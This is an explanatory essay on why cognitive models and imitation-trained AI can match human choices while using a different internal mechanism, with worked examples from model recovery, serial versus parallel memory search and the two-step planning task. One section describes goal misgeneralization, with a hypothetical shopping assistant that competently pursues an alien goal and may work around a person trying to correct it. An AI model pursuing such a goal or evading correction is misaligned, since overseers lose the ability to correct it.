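# Behaviorally accurate human models with the wrong internal mechanism

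## Matching behavior and matching mechanism

A cognitive model is a set of equations or a computer program that takes in what a person has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each thing the person might do next. Psychologists and neuroscientists build these models to find out how people learn, remember and decide. Developers of artificial intelligence also train systems to reproduce recorded human choices, actions or text, but they do it to make useful systems. Both groups judge their work largely by how well it matches the recorded behavior. But a model can match that behavior closely while its mechanism, meaning the internal steps and stored quantities that turn inputs into choices, differs from the one in the person's head. An AI system with a different mechanism could imitate people well in familiar situations but act quite unlike them in unfamiliar ones, perhaps even skillfully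 pursuing something that no person wants.

### Fitting a model to choices

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the craft with a gambling task. A participant chooses again and again between two slot machines. One pays out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and the participant has to discover which is which. One of the models they describe, the Rescorla–Wagner model, stores an estimated value V for each machine and corrects it after every play of that machine:

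V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the payout, 1 or 0, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single surprise moves the estimate. A second rule turns the two values into choice probabilities that favor the machine with the higher value, and a second parameter sets how strongly. V can't be observed in the data, so the model amounts to a hypothesis that the participant's mind holds something like V and uses it to choose.

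Researchers fit the model by searching for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood of the data is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the participant's actual choices, each calculated from the information available up to that point. A product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to handle, so researchers add the logarithms instead and usually flip the sign so that lower is better, which gives the negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, a choice assigned a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, and a choice assigned 0.2 adds 1.61. A model that always assigns 0.5 to each of two options scores 0.69 per choice.

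Low error on the data used for fitting proves little. Wilson and Collins imagine a "model" with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person chose. It fits perfectly but predicts nothing about a new setting. Researchers usually guard against this by scoring the model on data that wasn't used for fitting. A fairly demanding way to do this is to hold out whole participants, so that the model has to predict the choices of new people. According to Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments, beat older cognitive models on this test. Success on the test rules out mere memorizing, but held-out participants typically face the same kinds of situation as everyone else in the experiment. Nor does success show that the model works the way people do. Serre and Pavlick point out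 that Ptolemy's epicycles accurately predicted the movements of the planets from a false account of the heavens.

Training by imitation relies on much the same score. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. To make a chatbot, they continue training it on demonstrations, which are ideal responses that people have written to sample prompts. They then usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer, so a commercial chatbot is not a pure imitator. When the data are actions rather than text, the method is called behavioral cloning. Developers collect situations paired with what people did in them, and adjust a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

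### What a perfect fit leaves open

Suppose that the data are unlimited and the fit is as good as it can be. Write p for the person's probabilities of acting in a situation s, q for the model's, and D(s) for how often s comes up in training. The average negative log-likelihood then splits into two parts:

average score = (a part that depends only on how random the person is) + Σ D(s) · KL(p, q in situation s)

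KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much q differs from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A model with the best possible score must therefore match the person in every situation where D(s) is above zero. Where D(s) is zero, the model's behavior has no effect on the score. Behavior in rare situations has little effect, since a mismatch in one case out of a million hardly changes the average.

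What the trained system does in those situations still depends on its architecture, its starting point, and the tendency of the training procedure to settle on some solutions before others. These factors may well favor the human solution, but the fit to human behavior isn't evidence that they do.

In a hypothetical experiment, a person chooses between two snacks and picks the sweeter one 80% of the time. In every recorded trial, the sweeter snack is red and the other is green. A "sweetness" model gives the sweeter snack an 80% probability, and a "redness" model gives the red one 80%. Both models assign the same probabilities to every choice in the data, so both have an average log loss of 0.50 per choice. They would remain tied after a thousand more participants with the same tastes chose between the same snacks. Their predictions differ when the sweeter snack is green, because the sweetness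 model gives it 80% and the redness model gives it 20%. If the person chooses by sweetness, the redness model's average loss on such pairs is 1.33, nearly twice the 0.69 it would get by giving each snack 50%.

Other models also fit the original trials. A model might give sweetness a weight a and redness a weight b, and add them to get the log-odds of choosing a snack. The original trials fix only the sum, a + b = ln 4, or about 1.39, and every way of splitting it fits equally well. The separate weights are not identifiable, meaning that the available data could not determine them even in principle. On the new pairs, choices depend on a − b, so very few trials are enough to distinguish the sweetness model from the redness model. If the person takes the sweeter green snack in eight trials out of ten, the sweetness model makes those choices 4,096 times as probable as the redness model does.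 But designing these pairs required someone to suspect that color might matter. In real recordings, a great many features are correlated, and no one has a list of them.

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gives a related example of a box that puts out electrical spikes. An observer notices that a double spike comes before a single one, except after two long–short pairs, when the order reverses. A program that reproduces this pattern would be easy to write, but it would reveal almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code. A single spike is the letter e, a double spike is i, and the two long–short pairs spell c, so the observer has discovered the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted German, the pattern would disappear without any change to the wiring, but the observer's program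 would still follow the English rule.

### The same answers by different steps

In both of these examples a new situation exposes the wrong model. Sometimes no new situation can, at least as long as one looks only at the answers. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes up a puzzle about a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then returns 126 for the input 6. It might be following this rule:

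(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

Or it might follow a rule that is the same except that it ends in + (2n − n). The two agree for every number anyone could type in, but the second involves extra steps on the way. (An observer who had stopped at 5 would also have had a much simpler candidate, "return the input", which gives 6 for the next number and not 126. That is the snack problem over again.)

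Buller, citing a 1984 book by Pylyshyn, calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the transitions between states correspond too. The two rules above are only weakly equivalent. If one procedure can compute something, indefinitely many others can, so Buller argues that outputs alone could never identify the right one, which requires evidence about the intermediate states and transitions.

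Timing can provide such evidence. In a 1966 study described by Buller, Sternberg showed people between one and six digits and, two seconds later, asked whether a further digit had been on the list. People could search their memory until they found the digit, or they could always search the entire list. Both methods give the same answers, but the first should be quicker when the digit came early in the list. Reaction times rose with the length of the list and did not depend on the digit's position, which points to the second method, even though it is slower and seems wasteful, so simplicity would have been a poor guide to the mechanism.

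Reaction times don't always reveal the mechanism either. In *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, Gamboa discusses two models of how people quickly decide what they are seeing. In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. In the Bayesian model, the mind predicts what each possible stimulus would look like, compares these predictions with the noisy input, and updates its beliefs until they meet a criterion for deciding. Under certain assumptions, researchers can use the parameters of one model to calculate parameters for the other that produce the same choices and the same spread of reaction times. Gamboa concludes that a good fit is not, on its own, strong evidence for either process. Researchers can still have other grounds for preferring a model. The Bayesian modelers, for instance, argue that theirs explains how sensory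 input becomes evidence, which the drift-diffusion model leaves out.

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help to locate where two systems differ. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), the computational level is the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps the system uses to get near that solution, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's own example was a cash register. In *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, its computational level is the theory of addition, its algorithmic level is the method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, and its implementation level is the wires and transistors. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*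 (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) warns that a large AI model might match people at the computational level, by solving the same task, but differ from them at the algorithmic level. The redness model is a worse case because it solves a different problem from the person's, and the answers to the two problems happened to coincide in the data.

### When the mechanism includes a goal

Solving a different problem does not necessarily mean wanting something different. Pylyshyn asks why an audience has turned up to a lecture, and answers that people wanted to hear a talk and believed it would take place in that room at that hour. One can test this explanation by considering what they would have done if their beliefs had been different. If they had heard that the talk was cancelled, they would have stayed away. They would also have stayed away if their wants had been different, for example if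 they no longer cared about the subject.

This suggests a definition that works for both people and machines and requires no view about feelings. An internal goal is an outcome that a system represents and that its choices depend on, so changing the outcome's value or the route to it changes the choices. Take two systems that both fit the redness model. One reaches for whatever red surface is in front of it. The other represents getting a red snack as an outcome and selects actions that lead there. Both make the same choices in the snack trials. But when the red snack is in a green box and the green snack is in a red box, and both systems have registered this, the first reaches for the red box and the second opens the green one. If red snacks then lose their value for the second system, it should stop opening the green box without any retraining. The first system keeps reaching for the red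 box because it has no such value to change.

The effects of a wrong mechanism can vary, and it may be harmless. As Pylyshyn points out, computers do arithmetic by methods that no one learns at school, but this doesn't matter to a shopkeeper adding up a bill.

A wrong mechanism may instead produce a breakdown, in which performance drops sharply under new conditions and the errors serve no goal. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30. The likely reason for the gap is that the model learned by predicting text, where 30 appears more often. Nothing in the errors suggests that the model was pursuing another goal.

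The remaining possibility is competent pursuit of another goal. The system keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to reach an outcome other than the intended one. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. An imitation-trained system's goal is alien if it produced human-like choices in training but is not held by the people the system imitated. For example, a shopping assistant trained on the snack-eater's purchases might come to represent red snacks as the thing to get. It would find them again when the shop rearranged its shelves and order them from elsewhere when they sold out, passing over sweeter green ones every time.

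A breakdown can do serious damage, for example if the confused system is setting the dose of a drug. But a system with a goal can also find ways around obstacles, which may include a person trying to correct it. It is easy to confuse the two after seeing a single odd choice. An assistant that puts only 20% on a sweet green snack might be pursuing redness, or it might just have a habit of reaching for red things. Telling them apart takes further trials that change the value of the outcome or block the usual way of getting it.

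## How researchers test whether rival models can be told apart

Researchers use a check called model recovery to find out, before running an experiment, whether it can tell two models apart. They simulate each model doing the experiment, then analyze its choices as if a person had made them. Since they know which model made which choices, they can count how often the analysis identifies the right one.

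### Model recovery step by step

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* applies the check to five models of its two-slot-machine task. A random model chooses without regard to payouts, though it may prefer one side. A win-stay-lose-shift model repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that didn't, with occasional errors. The Rescorla–Wagner model learns a value for each machine. A choice-kernel model ignores payouts and favors the machine it has chosen most often recently. A combined model adds this preference to the learned values.

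Wilson and Collins drew parameter values at random for each model, had it make 1,000 choices, and did this 100 times over with fresh values. They then fitted all five models to every simulated dataset. To name a winner they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 log L + k log T

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 ln L + k ln T, where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices. Researchers prefer the model with the lowest BIC. The second term penalizes flexibility by adding 6.9 points per parameter when there are 1,000 choices.

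The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each model that produced data and a column for each model that won. With perfect recovery, every dataset would land in the column of the model that made it. A made-up matrix for two models, A and B, might look like this:

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A made the data | 90% | 10% |
| B made the data | 40% | 60% |

At first glance a verdict for A looks like the safer one, since the analysis recovers A so reliably. But each row starts from the true model, and with real data a researcher knows only the winner. To get from the winner back to the probable source, one inverts the matrix with Bayes' rule. If A and B were equally likely at the outset, then

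P(A made the data, given that A won) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

P(B made the data, given that B won) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

A result favoring B is therefore more trustworthy than one favoring A, because A is also selected for a large share of the data generated by B. Reliability also depends on how common each model is among the people studied. If only a quarter of people use A, a result favoring A is right 43% of the time.

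The same matrix can correct a count of how many participants use each model. Suppose 60 out of 100 participants are classified as using A. If a share x of all 100 really use A, the expected share classified as A is 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x), which equals 0.6 when x is 0.4. So an estimated 40 participants use A and 60 use B, even though more were classified as using A.

Wilson and Collins's own matrix is just as lopsided. The analysis correctly identified every dataset simulated from the random model, but only 30% of those from the combined model. Yet when the matrix was inverted to show how often each verdict was right, the figure was 54% for the random model and 97% for the combined model. The analysis attributed 34% of the Rescorla–Wagner model's datasets to the random model, because a learner that chooses very noisily looks much like someone pressing buttons at random. The combined model has three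 more parameters than the random one, so it starts almost 21 BIC points behind and is selected only when its distinctive pattern is clear in the data.

### What recovery can't settle

Part of that poor recovery came from the parameter values. When Wilson and Collins raised the parameters that make choices more consistent, without changing the experiment or the models, recovery of the combined model rose from 30% to 72%. Testing recovery on simulated players who choose consistently therefore doesn't show whether the models can be told apart in real players who choose less consistently. Wilson and Collins advise matching the simulated parameter range to the values fitted to the real data, and repeating the check if those values fall outside it.

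Recovery also depends on the experiment's design. In the original snack experiment, the analysis would end in a tie whether the simulated data came from the sweetness model or the redness model. That tie is a useful warning, but it appears only if the researcher has included the redness model. A researcher who had considered only sweetness and random choice would see excellent recovery and conclude that people choose by sweetness. I think this dependence on which models are included is the most serious limit for anyone interested in mechanisms.

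A comparison always produces a winner, even when none of the candidates resembles what went on in the person's head.

Likelihood alone cannot favor a simple model over a more flexible one that contains it. The combined model becomes the Rescorla–Wagner model when its leaning toward recent choices is set to zero, so it fits Rescorla–Wagner data at least as well. BIC offsets this advantage by penalizing extra parameters, but the penalty can be too large. In the noisier simulations, one of the two simpler models had the best BIC for 52% of the datasets that the combined model generated. BIC also counts parameters without regard to what they do, even though two models with one parameter each can differ greatly in how many patterns of behavior they can reproduce.

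Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, proposed directly measuring how well each model can mimic the other. A researcher fits both models to the real data, simulates many datasets from each model using the fitted parameter values, and refits both models to every simulated dataset. Each dataset gives a difference in fit between the two models. These differences form two distributions, one for each model used to generate the data, and the researcher checks where the difference for the real data falls relative to them.

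Suppose that A fits the real data better than B by 3 points of log-likelihood. A also fits better on the simulated data, by about 12 points when the data come from A and by about 2 when they come from B, because A can mimic B closely. A lead of 3 is then much more typical of data from B, so the evidence favors B even though A fits better. Because the simulations start from parameter values fitted to real people, the method also partly solves the problem of the parameter range. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) extended it to more than two models. The method still compares only the models it is given, though a difference on the real data far outside both simulated distributions would suggest that neither model is right.

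### When a good fit is weak evidence

Often a researcher has just one theory and a graph showing that it fits the data closely. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that psychologists were wrong to treat such graphs as support for a theory. They say readers also need to know what range of results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely those results were beforehand.

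Suppose a theory of learning fits an observed accuracy of 72%. If its parameters could have produced anything from 50% to 100%, the fit was guaranteed. The fit would be stronger evidence if the theory allowed only 70% to 75%, but not if the measurement were uncertain by 15 points either way, since results well outside the theory's range would then also have looked compatible with it. And if nearly everyone scores between 70% and 75% on this kind of task, any sensible theory would have fit.

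Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory whose first support came only from good fits to data. Critics offered six examples, including Kepler's. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the examples from outside psychology showed good practice, because it was clear what those theories ruled out and the data could plausibly have contradicted them. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, offers a way to calculate this. The prior predictive is the range of results a theory expects before seeing the data, and the data prior is the range of results that are plausible whether or not the theory is true. A test is strong when the theory's range covers only a small part of the plausible range.

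By this standard, a large neural network's close fit to human behavior is weak evidence that it has the right mechanism, because the same network could have fitted people who decided quite differently if trained on their choices. Testing it on held-out people adds little, since a network trained on that other population would probably have predicted its held-out members too.

### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole run

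Likelihood scores measure predictive performance, which is how well a model forecasts a person's next choice when given their real history at each step. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, contrast this with generative performance, a model's ability to produce the data when it runs by itself. They argue that modelers have put too much weight on comparing models with each other, and that they must simulate a model before they can show it to be false.

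A model that only repeats the last choice can predict a person's choices well even when the person is following the payouts. Suppose two slot machines swap their odds every 50 plays, and a person who follows the payouts stays with the same machine on 90% of plays. The repetition model gives the previous choice a probability of 0.9, so its average log loss is 0.33 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It could easily predict better than a learning model whose details are slightly wrong.

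When the repetition model plays on its own, it stays on a machine for ten plays on average and leaves whether or not the machine has been paying. Over a long session it spends half its time on the worse machine, while the person finds the better machine after each swap and mostly stays there. The model did well in the first test because it was given the person's last choice on every trial, and that choice already reflected what the person had learned.

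A chatbot writing a long answer, or a robot carrying out a task, builds on its own earlier steps, as a model does in a generative test. Predictive scores can therefore make an imitation-trained system look more accurate than it would be in use. Researchers have tested Centaur both predictively and generatively. Failing a generative test is strong evidence against a model as an account of the person, but passing one is weaker evidence for its mechanism, since the redness model, run by itself on the original snack pairs, would produce choices just like the sweetness model's.

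### Two ways of searching memory

The rival models in the snack experiment could not be told apart because the experiment was carelessly designed. Psychologists had a harder time separating the models of Sternberg's experiment on memory for short lists of digits. Stopping at the digit and going through the whole list are both serial methods, in which the mind finishes comparing one digit before it starts on the next. The mind might instead work in parallel, comparing all the digits at the same time, though some comparisons may finish sooner than others.

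Sternberg had an argument against this. Suppose each comparison takes 100 milliseconds on average and varies at random, following the exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next instant is the same however long the work has already gone on. To answer "no", the person has to wait for the slowest comparison. The average wait for n digits is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

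which gives 100, 150, 183 and 208 milliseconds for one to four digits. Each added digit costs less than the one before. Sternberg's participants showed a straight line instead, with every digit adding about 40 milliseconds, as a serial search would predict.

The argument assumes that an extra digit doesn't slow down work on the others. Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that several researchers soon noticed that, without this assumption, a parallel search can also produce a straight line. If the mind can make ten comparisons a second in total, and shares this capacity among all the unfinished digits, the first comparison to finish takes 100 milliseconds on average, no matter how many are running. The remaining digits then share the full capacity, so the next comparison takes another 100 milliseconds on average, and so on. Each extra digit therefore adds the same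 average time to the search.

The match goes deeper than the averages. Take two items, a and b, and a serial search that completes comparisons at a rate of 10 per second and takes a first with probability 0.6. Let t be the time until the first item is finished, and u the further time until the second is. The probability density for finishing a first, with these times, is

serial: 0.6 × 10e^(−10t) × 10e^(−10u)

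In the parallel search, work on a proceeds at a rate of 6 and on b at a rate of 4. For a to finish first at time t, a must finish at that moment, which has density 6e^(−6t), and b must still be unfinished, which has probability e^(−4t). All the capacity then passes to b, whose rate rises from 4 to 10:

parallel: 6e^(−6t) × e^(−4t) × 10e^(−10u) = 6e^(−10t) × 10e^(−10u)

Since 0.6 × 10 is 6, the two expressions are equal. When b finishes first, both searches have the density 4e^(−10t) × 10e^(−10u). The two searches therefore give the same probability to every combination of which item finishes first, how long it takes, and how long the other one takes. A researcher who could watch every comparison finish, and not just the final button press, would still see no difference. Model recovery on data from these two searches can do no better than chance, however many participants are tested.

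### Serial searches without a parallel twin

Some serial searches have no parallel equivalent of this kind. The parallel search compares both items at once, and the time until the first comparison finishes depends on their combined rate, whichever item finishes first. A serial search can match that only if its first comparison runs at the same rate for either item. Suppose instead that a serial search handles a at 20 per second and b at 5. The first comparison then takes 50 milliseconds on average when a comes first and 200 when b does. No exponential parallel model of the sort described here can reproduce this, because it would need two different combined rates at once. A serial search that always starts with a also has no truly parallel equivalent, because the matching model would have to give b a rate of zero until a was finished, which would make it serial.

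Serial models can mimic parallel ones more easily than the reverse. Any parallel search that processes *a* at rate v and *b* at rate w can be matched by a serial search whose first comparison runs at rate v + w and starts with *a* with probability v/(v + w). Townsend notes that, for reaction times, serial models are in some respects the more general class. He adds that this is a fact about the equations, and that a parallel machine built from gears or neurons still works differently from a serial one.

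Many psychologists continued to treat a straight-line rise in reaction time with the number of items as a sign of serial search. Some said the serial account was simpler, but Townsend doubts this. When people practice a search until extra items hardly slow them down, he finds it simpler to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process has become parallel. He also worries that if researchers call searches with rising reaction times serial by convention, they will soon accept it as fact. A rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited. Flat reaction times, however, are good evidence for parallel processing, because a serial search would have to speed up in exact proportion to its load to handle ten items as quickly as two.

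### Experiments that broke the tie

The way out was to keep the number of items fixed and change how hard each one is. The experimenter finds one factor that slows the comparison of item a only and another that slows item b only, and measures reaction times in all four combinations. The assumption that each factor affects only its own item goes by the name of selective influence. On trials where the answer is "no", the person has to finish both comparisons. If a fast comparison always took 100 milliseconds and a slow one 200, the totals would be:

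| Item a | Item b | Serial (ms) | Parallel (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 400 | 200 |
| slow | fast | 300 | 200 |
| fast | slow | 300 | 200 |
| fast | fast | 200 | 100 |

Slowing a adds 100 milliseconds to the serial search whether b is fast or slow. It adds no time to the parallel search if b is already slow, because the person is waiting for b anyway. The mean interaction contrast captures this difference in one number, the sum of the slow–slow and fast–fast times minus the sum of the two mixed times. It is 0 for the serial search and −100 milliseconds for the parallel search.

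Sternberg introduced an earlier version of this method in 1969, but it could only confirm that processing was serial. If the effects of the two factors weren't additive, researchers concluded that both factors had affected the same stage. Townsend and others later proved what parallel systems predict, so a negative contrast became evidence for a particular kind of parallel processing.

The averages are a rather blunt instrument, however. If the comparison times in the example vary exponentially around the same averages and don't affect each other, the parallel contrast shrinks from −100 to about −17 milliseconds. An experiment with too few trials could easily miss that and report a serial search. In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa published a sharper version that uses the whole distribution of reaction times. For each combination, S(t) is the probability that the person has not yet responded by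 time t. The survivor interaction contrast applies the same sum at every moment:

SIC(t) = S(slow, slow) − S(slow, fast) − S(fast, slow) + S(fast, fast)

With the fixed times in the table, the serial curve is −1 between 200 and 300 milliseconds, +1 between 300 and 400, and zero elsewhere. The parallel curve is −1 between 100 and 200 and never rises above zero. With real reaction times the steps become smooth, but the serial curve still dips below zero and then rises above it, with equal areas below and above zero, and the parallel curve stays negative. These shapes don't depend on the exponential or any other particular distribution.

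This test can separate the models where Sternberg's straight line could not, because in the mixed conditions one item is processed more slowly than the other, and the equivalent parallel model can't fully reproduce a serial search with unequal rates. A parallel model could still match the total reaction times if slowing a also changed the processing rate of b in exactly the right way. Selective influence, the assumption that each factor affects only its own item, rules this out, so the conclusion depends on choosing factors that satisfy it.

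Other designs also try to distinguish serial from parallel search. One that Townsend describes compares accuracy when five items appear together for 200 milliseconds with accuracy when each appears alone for 200 milliseconds. A serial search should do much worse when the items appear together, because it has only about 40 milliseconds for each, while a parallel search has the full 200 for every item in both conditions. Experiments of this kind have favored parallel processing. Another design fills the display with targets, so that finding any one of them is enough. Adding targets should speed up many parallel searches, because the first of several simultaneous comparisons tends to finish sooner when there are more of them, but it should make no difference to a serial search. It also makes no difference to a parallel model with fixed total capacity, whose first comparison takes 100 milliseconds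 to finish with one target or with six, so this design can't distinguish that model from a serial one. White and colleagues (2026) address this problem by building fixed-capacity parallel models alongside the standard serial and parallel ones, and by having all of them predict errors as well as response times.

Psychologists later applied the factorial method to Sternberg's own task, varying how much the test item sounded like each item in memory. Some participants' curves had the serial shape and others' had the parallel one, and the timing of the display also seemed to matter. In another experiment, 32 young adults each did 1,488 trials over eight sessions. Their pooled results followed Sternberg's model in the first session, but by the last three sessions they had moved well away from it, and it fitted only 13 participants. The straight line that had seemed to reveal how people search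 their memory was an average over people who may have searched in different ways.

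## Planning or habit in the two-step task

A commuter may turn left at a junction because turning left has worked well before, or because they know it leads where they want to go. On an ordinary morning, an observer could not tell which. Researchers who study reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, call the first method model-free and the second model-based. "Model" here means the learner's own map of its surroundings, not a scientist's theory of the learner. A model-free learner, or habit learner, stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every outcome, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. A model-based learner, or planner, stores where each action tends to lead and what each destination is currently worth, and uses these to work out the value of each action when it has to choose.

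### Rewards that come by the rare route

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people a gambling task with two steps per trial to distinguish planning from habit. At the first step, the person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to state a on 70% of trials (a common transition) and to state b on the other 30% (a rare one). Choosing B reverses these odds. Each state then offers two options, each with its own chance of paying a coin. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75% over the 201 trials, so participants have to keep learning. The experimenters told participants that each symbol led mainly to one state and that these odds would stay fixed, but not which symbol led to which state.

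The telling trials are those on which a person chooses A, lands in b anyway, and wins. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that each state has only one option and that every value starts at 0.5. A habit learner with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of A to 0.75, leaves B at 0.5, and so tends to choose A again. A planner instead raises the value of state b, V(b), to 0.75, and then calculates

value of A = 0.7 × V(a) + 0.3 × V(b) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

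value of B = 0.3 × V(a) + 0.7 × V(b) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner tends to switch to B, the symbol it didn't choose, because B is the better way of getting back to b. The full set of predictions looks like this:

| After choosing A | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| common transition to a, reward | repeat A | repeat A |
| rare transition to b, reward | repeat A | switch to B |
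| common transition to a, no reward | switch to B | switch to B |
| rare transition to b, no reward | switch to B | repeat A |

A habit learner is more likely to repeat its first-stage choice after a reward, whether the transition was common or rare. For a planner, reward and transition type interact, so a reward after a rare transition makes it less likely to repeat that choice.

The participants showed both. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the interaction in 10, and 7 people showed the two together. Daw and colleagues also fitted a hybrid model that runs both kinds of learning side by side and takes a weighted average of their values. The median weight on planning was 39%. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum also reflected a mixture of the two. The researchers had expected a purely model-free signal in this region, which earlier work had tied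 to model-free learning. The planning part of the signal was larger in people whose choices showed more planning.

### A better incentive and a false signature

The original task gives people almost no reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both learners with parameters tuned to maximize reward. The planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%. Neither did detectably better than an agent that picked its first symbol at random and learned only at the second step. The first choice has little effect on reward. If the best option in one state is rewarded 65% of the time and the best in the other 55%, the right symbol leads to a reward on 62% of trials and the wrong one on 58%.

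Human volunteers who have been told the rules plan anyway, but animals tend to use an easy strategy, such as always choosing the same side. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified task in which the first choice matters more, like those they understood laboratories to be developing for animals. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each second-step state has a single option. One state is rewarded on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The right first choice therefore leads to a reward 68% of the time and the wrong one 32%. In simulation, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%, so they made the right first choice about 91% and 76% of the time, respectively.

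The change also made the usual analysis unreliable, because the plain habit learner now showed the pattern used to identify a planner. It was more likely to repeat a choice after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one. Yet its updating rule has no term for the transition, so the transition can't have influenced it.

The explanation is what the habit learner had learned before the trial began. For a habit learner that chooses correctly 76% of the time, 93% of rewards after a common transition follow a correct choice, because that outcome is more likely after a correct choice than a wrong one. A reward after a rare transition is more likely after a wrong choice, and the figure drops to 44%. On trials without a reward, the figures are reversed, with 93% after a rare transition and 44% after a common one. When the habit learner chooses correctly, it has usually built up a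 strong preference for that symbol, whereas its wrong choices tend to come when its values for the two symbols are close. So after a rewarded common transition, it often repeats its choice because it already preferred that symbol.

Akam and colleagues tested a correction that earlier researchers had proposed. The standard analysis is a logistic regression that predicts whether the agent will repeat its first choice from the last trial's outcome, its transition, and the interaction between the two. The corrected version adds a predictor for whether the last choice was the right one, meaning the one that usually leads to the better-paying state. With this predictor, the habit learner's interaction effect disappeared, and the planner's shrank by about a third but remained clear. The correction has to suit the task, though. When payouts drifted at random instead of swapping in blocks, a right-or-wrong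 predictor left some of the false sign of planning in place, and Akam and colleagues had to use the size of the gap between the two states' payouts instead. The correction can also require more data, because the new predictor overlaps with the interaction.

The artifact is tiny in the original task, so it doesn't undermine the finding that people plan. But researchers often modify the task to study new questions, and *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise found that fairly small design changes can make pure habit learners produce the interaction.

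### Fixed rules that pass for plans

The corrected regression can't distinguish a planner from two other agents that Akam and colleagues built. Both produce the planner's pattern because they do respond to the combination of reward and transition, but neither looks ahead.

The "reward-as-cue" agent treats the end of the last trial as one of four signals, which are reward in a, reward in b, no reward in a, and no reward in b. For each signal, it stores separate values for A and B and updates them by ordinary habit learning. Suppose that either state is equally likely to be the rich one, and a reward then arrives in b. The chance that b is the rich state rises to 80%, so on the next trial B will lead to reward about 61% of the time and A about 39%. After enough trials, the agent learns to choose B after a reward in b. It likewise learns to choose A after a reward in a, B after no reward in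 a, and A after no reward in b.

These are exactly the planner's choices in the table, but the agent stores no information about where A and B lead. Its four habits keep working when the payouts swap, because a win in b favors B whichever state was rich before. In the reduced task, this agent earned more than the standard habit learners. The reward-as-cue agent can be distinguished from a planner because it responds only to the last trial, while a planner's choices depend on several past trials, whose influence gradually fades.

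The "latent-state" agent has a longer memory. It assumes the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, a-rich or b-rich, and keeps a running probability for each. Suppose both probabilities start at 50% and the agent then wins in b. That outcome is four times as likely if b is rich, so the probability of b-rich rises to 80%. The agent lowers this to about 79% to allow for a small chance, say 2%, that the payouts have just swapped. If the next trial ends in a without a reward, which is again four times as likely when b is rich, the probability rises to 94%. The agent then chooses by a fixed rule that Akam and colleagues wrote into it. It usually chooses B if b is probably rich, and A if a is probably rich.

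Because the evidence accumulates over trials, the influence of each trial fades gradually, as it does for the planner. The agent's earnings in the reduced task also did not differ significantly from the planner's. The agent has some knowledge of the task, namely that the payouts swap, but it never infers that B leads to b and that the coins are at b.

Reversing the transitions, so that A now usually leads to b, would expose this. A planner that keeps track of transitions will begin to choose A when b is rich, but the latent-state agent, with its old rule, will keep choosing B and end up mostly in the poor state. Akam and colleagues suggest adding such reversals to the task. A fixed rule could in principle still work, but it would have to combine where rewards have come from with where each action has been leading, which is much harder to learn.

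They also ran a recovery check, fitting the planner, two kinds of habit learner, the reward-as-cue agent and the latent-state agent to data simulated from each. Each agent's own model fitted its data best, on both the original and the reduced task, so these five strategies are identifiable given enough data. But they simulated ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, and the differences in fit were small, particularly on the original task. A person typically does about 200 trials, may mix several strategies, and is unlikely to follow any of the equations exactly.

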